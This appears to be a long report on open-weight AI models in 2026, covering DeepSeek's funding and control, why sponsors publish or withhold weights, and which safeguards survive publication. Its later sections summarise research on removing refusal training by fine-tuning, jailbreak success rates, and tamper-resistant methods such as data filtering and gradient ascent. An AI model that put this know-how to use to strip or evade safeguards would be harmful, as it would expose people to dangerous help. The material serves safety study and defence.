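By June 2026, DeepSeek was famous enough for Liang to raise outside money on terms that would have seemed unrealistic in 2023. The company raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion. Two months earlier, according to The Decoder, reports had suggested a round of at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation.

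The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays the terms from The Information. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, where he makes the decisions and they share the profits. They got no votes in DeepSeek and can't sell their stakes for five years. The only exception was China's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, which invested directly, kept its votes and doesn't have to wait to sell.

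Liang contributed the most, about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion). Earning that much from High-Flyer's fees alone would have taken more than three and a half years as good as 2025, before tax and expenses. He may also have used gains on his own money in the funds, or other assets. Tencent, which owns WeChat, reportedly invested about 10 billion yuan, and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The state fund had considered leading the round but put in only about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*.

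DeepSeek hadn't confirmed these terms by late July, and 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek的悖论* (2026) warned that reports differed on the amounts, investors and shareholdings. Better information came in August, when the robot maker Unitree sold shares to DeepSeek and had to describe its new shareholder. 金融界's *宇树科技IPO定价出炉* (2026), citing a statement from DeepSeek, reports that Liang owned 31.0 per cent of DeepSeek directly and controlled another 68.7 per cent through two partnerships, for a total of 99.7 per cent.

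The remaining 0.28 per cent probably belongs to the state fund, since $150 million would buy about 0.3 per cent of a company worth $50 billion. If so, the fund's votes can't affect an ordinary shareholder decision. The Chinese government has other ways to influence DeepSeek that don't require a shareholding.

### What changed once outsiders had invested

DeepSeek paused a second funding round in July, restarted it in August and raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to 黄 and The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. In November, company records showed that a new partnership for investors held 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts the final amount at 105.5 billion yuan, citing earlier reports, although DeepSeek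 hasn't disclosed the figure.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
| Amount raised | Over 50 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation, including new money | Over 350 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's contribution | About 20 billion yuan | Not disclosed |
| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65 per cent | 67.4 per cent |

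The stakes in the table come from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* and measure Liang's financial interest, not his votes. He seems to have put little of his own money into the second round. If he had bought nothing, selling 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek to others would have reduced his stake from 81.65 to about 67.5 per cent, which is almost exactly his stake after the round.

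Liang still kept control. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東* reports that a company he owns 99 per cent of manages the new partnership, and that most outside investors again have no votes. They received little information and had almost no room to negotiate. So many people wanted to invest that some existing investors resold access to their stakes through separate companies, and Liang began checking the ultimate investors himself.

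State money has become more important. The state AI fund supplied about 2 per cent of the first round, while state-owned investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied more than a fifth of the second. BGR puts the second-round share at 27 per cent but seems to have mixed up the rounds, since it includes the state fund's $150 million from June.

DeepSeek's hiring has changed more visibly than its ownership. 黄 reports that the company has about 300 staff and some 150 vacancies in a single team. Filling them would enlarge the company by half. The team develops the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. DeepSeek is also building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). The hiring and the data centre each require much more money than a small research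 group on a borrowed cluster.

The new jobs also bring DeepSeek closer to making products. Mint reports that some investors have pressed it to find more ways to charge users, and that agents, which carry out tasks for a customer, could provide income. But agents are also a major subject of AI research, and DeepSeek might have expanded this work without pressure. It also made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent around the time of the first round, although raising prices would have been the most obvious way to increase revenue.

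Before that round, Liang told investors that AGI and basic research came before short-term profit and that DeepSeek would continue to release open models. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeated the AGI goal several times in May. DeepSeek has since published V4.1 Flash under the MIT License. On 3 December, however, it set conditions for withholding its most capable weights, which qualifies Liang's 2024 promise not to adopt a closed approach. The new policy followed the outside investment, but the timing is weak evidence that investors asked for it, since they have almost no votes.

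A stock market listing would test Liang's independence more severely. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) cites a September Reuters report that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare one. The listing could take place in 2027. DeepSeek would then have to publish regular accounts, and shareholders who disliked its spending could sell at any time. 虎嗅网 quotes a remark from a DeepSeek meeting around the time of the June round that the first few dozen employees had never thought about going public, and that anyone who had would not have joined.

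## What other sponsors pay for, and when they stop publishing weights

Liang could give DeepSeek's models away because he also controlled the fund that paid for them. Most other sponsors answer to shareholders or investors who expect a return. In Interconnects, Lambert argued that very few businesses have a real financial reason to build open models, and that companies mostly released them out of hope, principle or generosity. He found a strong financial reason only for Nvidia. That seems slightly too strict, since several companies now earn money from business built around models they have published. But Meta and Alibaba each withheld the weights of a flagship model in 2026, probably in part to sell access to it.

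### How a free model can earn money

Economists call two products complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. A developer that publishes weights makes the model free, so it gains if it also sells something people need to run or use the model, such as computing. It loses some of what it could have earned by selling access. The yearly gain is roughly

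G = m × S − L

Here S is the extra sales of the other product, m is the profit margin on those sales, and L is the lost profit on access to the model.

Suppose a cloud company makes $50 million a year from selling access to its model, and publishing the weights would send 40 per cent of that business to other hosts. L is then $20 million. If the company's other services have a 20 per cent margin, it must sell $100 million more of them to break even. If the licence stops large hosts from competing and only 10 per cent of the business is lost, it needs $25 million. The conditions that Moonshot and Mistral attach to hosting follow the same commercial logic.

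The formula leaves out benefits that don't appear as sales. Lambert points out that one good open model can win a company many users without a marketing campaign or contracts with large customers, and that AI companies have raised a lot of money with less than that to show investors. Open models can also help with recruitment, which mattered to Liang.

### Companies that sell something else

Nvidia loses almost nothing by publishing models, because it earns its money from chips. Lambert adds that Nvidia learns what its next chips will need to do by working with people who build on open models. Nvidia also gains from other developers' open models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in summer 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said people should use excellent open models. He then signed a public letter supporting open weights, along with Microsoft, Meta and the venture capital firm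 Andreessen Horowitz. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* suggests they all see open models as a source of demand for what they sell or invest in.

Alibaba has a similar but weaker reason. It sells cloud computing, designs AI chips and plans to build 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Someone who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent computing from Alibaba, but can just as easily run the model on a competitor's servers. This is less of a risk for Nvidia, since many of those servers contain its chips.

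Tencent pays to develop its own models, most recently Hy4, and has reportedly invested in DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's models turn out better, Tencent would still own part of the company that made them.

A device maker such as Xiaomi could benefit if free models made its phones and other products more useful. Apple is a clearer example, although it didn't pay for the model. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* reports that Meta adapted Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model, to run on two linked Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model's 816 billion parameters would need most of that memory. Anyone who wants this set-up has to buy two of Apple's most expensive desktop computers.

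### Companies that sell access to their models

Moonshot has no phones or advertising to subsidise its models. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* reports that Moonshot's annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year) reached $300 million in June 2026, and that the company planned to go public in as little as six months. That revenue is about nine times the rough estimate of $33 million for Kimi K3's final training run, though it also has to cover staff, experiments and the computing that customers use.

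Moonshot earns part of this money by offering a model itself before anyone else can host it. When it announced Kimi K3, people could use the model only through Moonshot's own app and paid service, so the early interest brought it customers. Like Z.ai, it also sells subscriptions for programmers, called coding plans. Lambert reports very high demand for these plans even though the models are open, because most people would rather pay for a cheap service than run a large model themselves.

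A larger company can undermine this strategy. In mid-July, while Moonshot was still selling exclusive access to K3, Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, promised to publish its weights and offered a preview at 10 per cent of the standard price. In The Decoder's view, the announcement was partly meant to draw attention from Moonshot. Alibaba can use money from its other businesses to fund a cheap or free model for much longer than a start-up can.

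Mistral and Thinking Machines also have outside investors, but only Mistral requires companies that sell access to its largest open model to get a commercial licence. Thinking Machines forgoes that income and has to raise money in a market where funding is highly concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60 per cent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to figures from PitchBook, a financial data company, cited by Axios.

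Z.ai and MiniMax are also selling their latest models before publishing the weights. If these delays grow longer, the companies will increasingly resemble closed developers that publish their older models. In late 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure whether Chinese developers' various ways of making money from open weights would last. They also wrote that government support had played a substantial part in the spread of Chinese open models, and warned that this support might not continue.

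### Closed developers and non-profits

Google and OpenAI publish the weights of smaller models and sell access to their best ones. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are available under the Apache 2.0 license, while Gemini and GPT-6 Astra remain closed.

Google used a similar approach long before language models. Lambert quotes the investor Bill Gurley, who argued in 2011 that Google never meant to profit from its Android operating system or Chrome browser. It gave them away, and even paid phone makers to use Android, so that no other company could come between its search engine and the public. Google kept its search and advertising code closed. Small open models could similarly protect a closed developer by leaving less room for a competitor's cheap model. Lambert thinks AI companies are still far from doing this, because most of them see the model itself as the product.

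A small model also competes less with the developer's main product. Lambert describes businesses that want to move simple, repetitive tasks to open models that are ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper. A closed developer would lose some of that work to open models anyway. OpenAI has nevertheless argued, like Anthropic, that open models could be dangerous, and critics accused both companies of seeking regulation that would hurt their competitors.

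The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, releases the training data, training code and evaluation methods for its OLMo models as well as the weights, according to AI Central. Ai2 doesn't depend on selling access to OLMo, so it would gain little from secrecy. But its models are not among the strongest, and Lambert considers the small ones a major step down in quality from Qwen's. Switzerland's publicly funded Apertus project is also non-commercial, but two projects are too few to show whether non-commercial funding could support a model near the frontier.

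### Meta's closed flagship and its return to open weights

The usual explanation for Llama was that Meta, which sells advertising in its apps, released free models so that other companies couldn't charge it heavily for the AI those apps need. Lambert thinks this strategy became hard to follow once competitive models cost billions of dollars to build.

Llama 4 disappointed in 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to benchmark questions. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta paid $14.3 billion that June for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. On 8 April 2026 the reorganised laboratory launched Muse Spark, which The Decoder described as Meta's first model without open weights. Meta didn't publish a paper on the model's architecture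 either.

The summer before, Zuckerberg had given a safety reason for such a change, citing risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). When Meta launched Muse Spark, it said it had tested the model extensively because of its ability in areas of science with both beneficial and dangerous uses. The launch was closed, but the tests don't establish that Meta withheld the weights because of danger.

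Outside observers mostly inferred commercial reasons. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) describes a shift towards models that Meta could keep to itself and charge people to use. The new laboratory may also have wanted to prove itself before releasing any models openly. Axios' *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control* (2026) supports this, reporting that Meta would resume some open releases now that the laboratory was up and running, a plan Axios had already reported in April. If so, Meta never meant to stop publishing altogether.

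Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first open Muse model, on 10 August, four months after Muse Spark. Meta had distilled it from the Muse line down to 30 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, and licensed it under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta also promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October, with 816 billion total parameters and 42 billion active, as CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reported. Meta calls it the most capable open-weight model from an American company, though Thinking Machines' Inkling has more parameters.

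Zuckerberg explained the return in a public letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world. He opposed restricting foreign models and asked the US government to remove hurdles for American ones.

Nolan (2026) offers less idealistic reasons in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it needed to regain momentum and reassure investors. Open weights also distinguished it from those companies and gave it an argument for government support. PPC Land, an advertising industry site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and no mention of advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. With that income, Meta can afford to lose most sales of model access.

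The licence for Muse Spark Open is better evidence of Meta's commercial plans than the letter. The user threshold in Llama 4's licence protected Meta's social networks, because it mainly affected the owners of other giant apps. Under the new licence, companies with over $20 million in yearly revenue must sign a separate agreement before they sell access to the model, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. These terms protect a business in selling AI models. Meta published a large version of the same model six months after the closed launch, which weakens the safety explanation for keeping it closed. Meta says it gave that version extra safety training, so safety may still have accounted for part of the delay.

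### Alibaba's return to a closed flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without publishing its weights, three months after publishing those of its previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max. That 2.4-trillion-parameter model was the first in the Max class with public weights, according to 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026). Even then, Alibaba's own cloud version had extra features for business use, and Qwen's model page lists a custom licence instead of Apache 2.0.

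Alibaba had long opened its smaller models while keeping larger ones closed. In the spring it published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B after launching the larger Qwen3.6-Plus, as The Decoder's *Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6 leads Google's Gemma 4 across agentic coding benchmarks* reported. It did the same with Qwen4, releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, again under Apache 2.0. A compressed copy can run on a single graphics card, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*.

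Alibaba announced that Qwen4-Max would stay closed and that smaller versions would follow. Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* reports that Alibaba also filtered material on offensive hacking out of part of the training data and added safeguards to stop the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Alibaba's announcements of the release plan and the safeguards don't explain why it withheld the weights.

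Ding and Anderson, two journalists covering Chinese AI, connect the decision to a proposed Chinese export ban on models with dangerous cyber abilities. The proposal might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. Alibaba had reason to worry about that restriction, since it claimed that Qwen4-Max beat the best American models in coding. If the rule took effect, Alibaba could stop offering a service abroad, but it couldn't recall published weights.

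But Moonshot faced the same draft rule and still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, after reducing the model's offensive cyber abilities. Alibaba took a similar precaution with Qwen4-Max but still withheld the weights. The two companies may have judged the legal risk differently. Alibaba is much larger and is preparing to list its chip unit in Hong Kong, so it has more to lose from a dispute with regulators.

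Mint suggests a commercial reason, that Alibaba can keep its flagship for itself while maintaining an open platform. This is plausible, because most downloads are of small models and very few people can run one with 2.4 trillion parameters, so Alibaba loses few downloads by withholding it. In the formula, publishing Qwen4-Max would add little to S, while L would be larger than for any other Qwen model.

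Competition may have outweighed this in the summer, when Moonshot was about to publish Kimi K3. But competition can't be the whole explanation, because Alibaba didn't respond in the same way when Moonshot published another strong model in November. The export proposal appeared between the two decisions, so it may have been the deciding factor, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

### Whether the source of money matters

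The amounts in the table show the different ways sponsors pay for their models and are not comparable with one another. A dash means no figure is given.

| Sponsor | Developer | Money or planned investment | Publishes | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising company | Meta | $59.36 billion in quarterly advertising revenue (reported August 2026) | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | The original Muse Spark |
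| Cloud company | Alibaba | 20 gigawatts of data centres planned by 2032 | Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen4-Max |
| Device maker | Xiaomi | – | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | – |
| Chip maker | Nvidia | $12.93 billion for Hugging Face (agreed September 2026) | More than 500 models | Its chip designs |
| Start-up selling access | Moonshot | $300 million annual recurring revenue (June 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Control over large hosts |
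| Start-up selling access | Z.ai | – | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.4, for now |
| Closed developer | OpenAI | $122 billion raised (March 2026) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-6 Astra |
| Non-profit | Ai2 | – | OLMo, with its data and code | – |
| Hedge-fund founder, then investors | DeepSeek | More than 150 billion yuan raised (June to autumn 2026) | V4 Pro, V4.1 Flash | Details of its training data |

A developer's source of money is a poor guide to its main direction of research. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot all build sparse mixture-of-experts models for coding and long tasks. Qwen4-Max uses 3.0 per cent of its parameters for each token and Muse Spark Open uses 5.1 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse Spark needed less than a tenth of the computing of Llama 4 Maverick for the same capabilities. American export controls don't limit Meta's access to Nvidia's chips, so a chip shortage can't be the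 only reason developers work on efficiency.

The sponsor's main business has more influence on what a model is tested for. Alibaba, an online retailer, had Qwen3.8-Max run a simulated shop, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks*. Meta wants an assistant for WhatsApp, Instagram and its smart glasses, and in its own tests Muse Spark led its rivals on difficult health questions. Companies choose such demonstrations to attract customers, though, so the results may reflect marketing more than research.

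A model's size and sales potential seem to predict its openness better than its sponsor. Meta, Alibaba, Google and OpenAI all publish small models under Apache 2.0, while the largest models often come with a custom licence or no weights at all. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines are exceptions that publish large models under permissive terms, though their financial histories are very different. Non-profit funding has the clearest effect, since Ai2 publishes even its training data.

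Safety practices don't depend on how developers are funded either. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot earn their income in different ways, but all three reduced their models' offensive cyber abilities in the same autumn. A better explanation seems to be that they share a government and had all seen the summer's attacks by American AI agents. The October export proposal can't explain every precaution, because Z.ai had already reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the model in August.

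Only two major sponsors have withheld a flagship model's weights after publishing those of an earlier one, which is too few cases to separate these influences. Both are large public companies, but no evidence shows that shareholders asked them to withhold the weights. Moonshot and DeepSeek could provide a better test if they go public, because their shareholders would change while their researchers and chips stayed largely the same.

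## Which safeguards are lost on publication and which can remain

A developer loses most of its control over a model once the weights are public. Service-level safeguards, such as filters, account checks and monitoring, run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to copies run elsewhere. Built-in safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests, are part of the weights and come with every copy, but anyone who has a copy can change them.

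The table shows how nine safeguards work in a closed service, in the app or paid service of a developer that also publishes its weights, and on a downloaded copy.

| Safeguard | Closed service | Open developer's own service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Work, though false accounts get through | Work, but only for this service | Absent |
| Rate limits | Work | Work, but only for this service | Absent; only the hardware limits use |
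| Input and output filters | Work, with failures | Work, with failures | Only if the person running the model installs them |
| Monitoring | Works | Works, but only for this service | Absent |
| Account bans | Work until the user opens another account | Weak, since a banned user can download the model | Absent |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Reach every user of the service | Only if the person running the model installs them |
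| Withdrawal of the model | Works | Ends the service but leaves the copies | Impossible |
| Refusal training | Works, with failures | Works, with failures | Easy to remove |
| Filtering of training data | Limits what the model knows | Limits what the model knows | Remains, but costly retraining can undo it |

The safeguards in the middle column offer less protection than they seem to. DeepSeek can ban someone from its app, but that person can still download V4.1 Flash and run it without an account.

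### Safeguards that run on a server

An identity check connects requests to a person or company, and a rate limit caps how many requests an account can send. A filter examines each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a dangerous project.

These safeguards support one another. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could help develop biological weapons. According to CBS News, it banned and reported the accounts, then used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines would probably never have noticed the misuse, and it would have had no accounts to ban.

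A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the ability to roll back a faulty version for all users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside testers found that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for downloaded copies of its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month.

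Cloud companies that host open-weight models can run the same checks as a closed developer, but each company decides whether to run them. Z.ai requires a security review for GLM-5.3, but only for the largest hosts.

A developer can also run the model as a service for a while before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues list this staged release among the methods that need more research, because it lets the developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Moonshot and Z.ai already sell access first, mostly for commercial reasons, and the delay gives them some chance to do this. However, a few weeks of use by paying customers may not reveal what a determined attacker would do with the weights.

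### DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its filter

DeepSeek has published unusually clear figures on how much a service-level filter contributes to safety. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, describes a two-stage filter. The first stage checks each user's question against a list of words that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, the second stage sends the question and R1's answer to DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety rules. V3 identifies which rules, if any, the answer breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract it.

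DeepSeek wrote 20 questions for each of 28 types of harm in both Chinese and English, 1,120 in total. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and its labels matched those of human judges on more than 95 per cent of a sample. DeepSeek then combined the questions with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training. The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe or refusals.

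| Model | Unsafe, direct question | Refused, direct question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
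| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to a quarter of direct questions, and *DeepSeek-R1* classes it as "relatively unsafe". The filter cut unsafe answers by two-thirds for direct questions and by a factor of 20 for jailbreaks, in the latter case mostly by refusing nearly everything. With the filter on, jailbreaks produced fewer unsafe answers than direct questions did, perhaps because they contained more of the filter's keywords.

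*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable with GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions, where the two models are about three percentage points apart, but under jailbreaks R1 gave almost three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. The closed models' results include any filters their developers run, so the comparison is between R1 as downloaded and GPT-4o as customers get it, which is the relevant one here.

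The safety report also says that R1 handled questions about crime exceptionally well, but this is true only with the filter. Without it, 28.9 per cent of R1's answers in that category were unsafe, the highest rate of any model tested. The filter reduced this to 6.6 per cent.

Without the filter, R1 scored only 35 out of 100 on HarmBench, a public safety test. DeepSeek attributes much of this to questions about copyright, such as requests for song lyrics, which have little to do with danger. V3 also has open weights but resisted jailbreaks much better than R1, so publication doesn't fully explain R1's weakness.

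DeepSeek published its instructions for the second stage of its filter and advised companies that run R1 to build a similar one. A responsible company can do this at little cost, but someone who wants unsafe answers will leave the filter out.

### Why refusal training is easy to undo

A model learns most of its facts and skills in pretraining. The later training that teaches it to refuse changes how it responds to requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. In a 2023 study, Jain and colleagues compared the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Someone who can alter the weights therefore only has to weaken the refusals to get at dangerous knowledge the model already has.

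*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had consistently undone earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often far fewer. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and its weights change once. Pretraining a frontier model takes many thousands of steps, with much larger batches.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Several studies cited by Casper and colleagues found that this can happen even when the training material is harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its clinical notes might make it refuse less without intending to or knowing it.

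Models deliberately altered to stop refusing requests are now common. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified with one popular technique, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. CBS News later counted more than 8,000. Hugging Face grew far less than tenfold in that time, so most of the increase must have another cause. WXXI News attributes the increase to software that automates work that used to require an expert.

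These counts come from a search for the technique's name. They leave out private models and models altered in other ways, but they probably include many copies of the same model in different formats. They also don't show how people use the models. The head of an AI security company told WXXI News that such models help catch criminals and support cybersecurity research, and another researcher said the police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. The developer of one modification program objects to letting a few large companies decide what an AI model may discuss.

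The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that Hugging Face can restrict models made for harmful purposes. This would make them harder to find, but people could still share copies elsewhere or modify the original model themselves.

### Safeguards on closed models also fail

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models aren't secure either. In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks got unsafe answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a quarter of the time and from GPT-4o nearly a third of the time. Anthropic's identity checks also failed to stop the fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Chinese laboratories. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning on their own servers, and researchers have used such services to weaken a model's refusals without having its weights.

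This reply is correct about any single safeguard, but it leaves out what a developer can do after one fails. Anthropic could detect the fraudulent accounts, close them and make the next attempt more expensive. OpenAI or Anthropic can block a known jailbreak for every user, but someone who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model can use that copy indefinitely. Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless". That is roughly right for filters and refusals but too strong for a model that never learned the dangerous material.

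### Filtering the training data

If a developer removes dangerous material before pretraining, the model never learns it, so an attacker has to teach it rather than recover it from the finished model. To test how much teaching this takes, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One model saw all the text, and the others saw versions without material related to biological threats.

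Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a large model would have cost too much, so the researchers used two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology papers. Over 91 per cent of documents contained at most one of these terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by another language model, read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. Those above a threshold were removed.

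The classifier used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and discarded every document the list had flagged. This removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining data, including a lot of harmless biology.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological threats. Each question has four options, but always choosing the longest gets 46 per cent right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. On this version the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

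The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject, using 305 million tokens of scientific text. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those protections but didn't affect the filtered models.

This barrier is modest in absolute terms. The attack used 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $70 at the $2 per processor-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and they expect good training text to be harder to get. The question set and papers they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble and were chosen to be fairly harmless. Nobody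 has measured how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

The models were also about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro and deliberately undertrained. They were never trained as assistants, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also reports more than tenfold resistance, but that figure apparently comes from the same study, so it isn't independent evidence.

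Later experiments partly address how model size affects filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines models trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks. The effect grew with model size, from 35 million to 3 billion parameters. If language models behave the same way, filtering may work better on frontier models than in small experiments, but even the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model.

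*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies a filter that works on individual tokens instead of whole documents. It also suggests a way to serve legitimate users who need the filtered material, such as trusted biologists. Most of a filter's benefit comes early in training, so a developer could train a filtered model and later teach the missing material to a separate version for those users. The same retraining would still be quite expensive for an attacker.

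### Why supplied information defeats the filter

A model trained on filtered data lacks certain facts, but it can still use them if they are in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but easy with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A developer can't prevent this by removing more documents, because understanding an unfamiliar text is a general skill that users need for other tasks.

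*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences, but warns that it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a search tool retrieves. This weakness matters more as models become agents that search the web and open files.

O'Brien and colleagues expect a model to add little when someone can find the information themselves, since they can also read it without the model. This seems right for a single fact in a single paper. Their argument is less reassuring when the answer is scattered over hundreds of technical papers that a novice couldn't understand, because capable models are good at combining and explaining such material.

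### Training a model to resist tampering

Other methods try to protect the model during or after training. Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues tested, trains a model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal signals while ordinary text is processed as before. Filtering leaves a model able to use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but models with circuit breaking failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt included the abstract. Combining the two methods gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

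The researchers also tried teaching a model false information. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with subtle errors in one version and drastic errors in another, and mixed the results into the training data. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering. In later fine-tuning, the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

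A more promising method works during pretraining. Normally, each training step changes the weights *w* to reduce the model's prediction error:

w ← w − η·g

Here g is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the change. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reversed the sign for unwanted text:

w ← w + η·g

Gradient ascent makes a model worse at predicting chosen text. Researchers alternated it with ordinary training on filtered data, using medical papers as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model to the level of an unfiltered one.

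If that result held for dangerous biology, an attacker might run out of suitable text. The 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* already came from two passes through the same papers. But the method also makes the model slightly worse at predicting text the developer wants to keep. Glarou and Jaggi found that this trade-off improved as models grew, but they have not shown this near frontier size.

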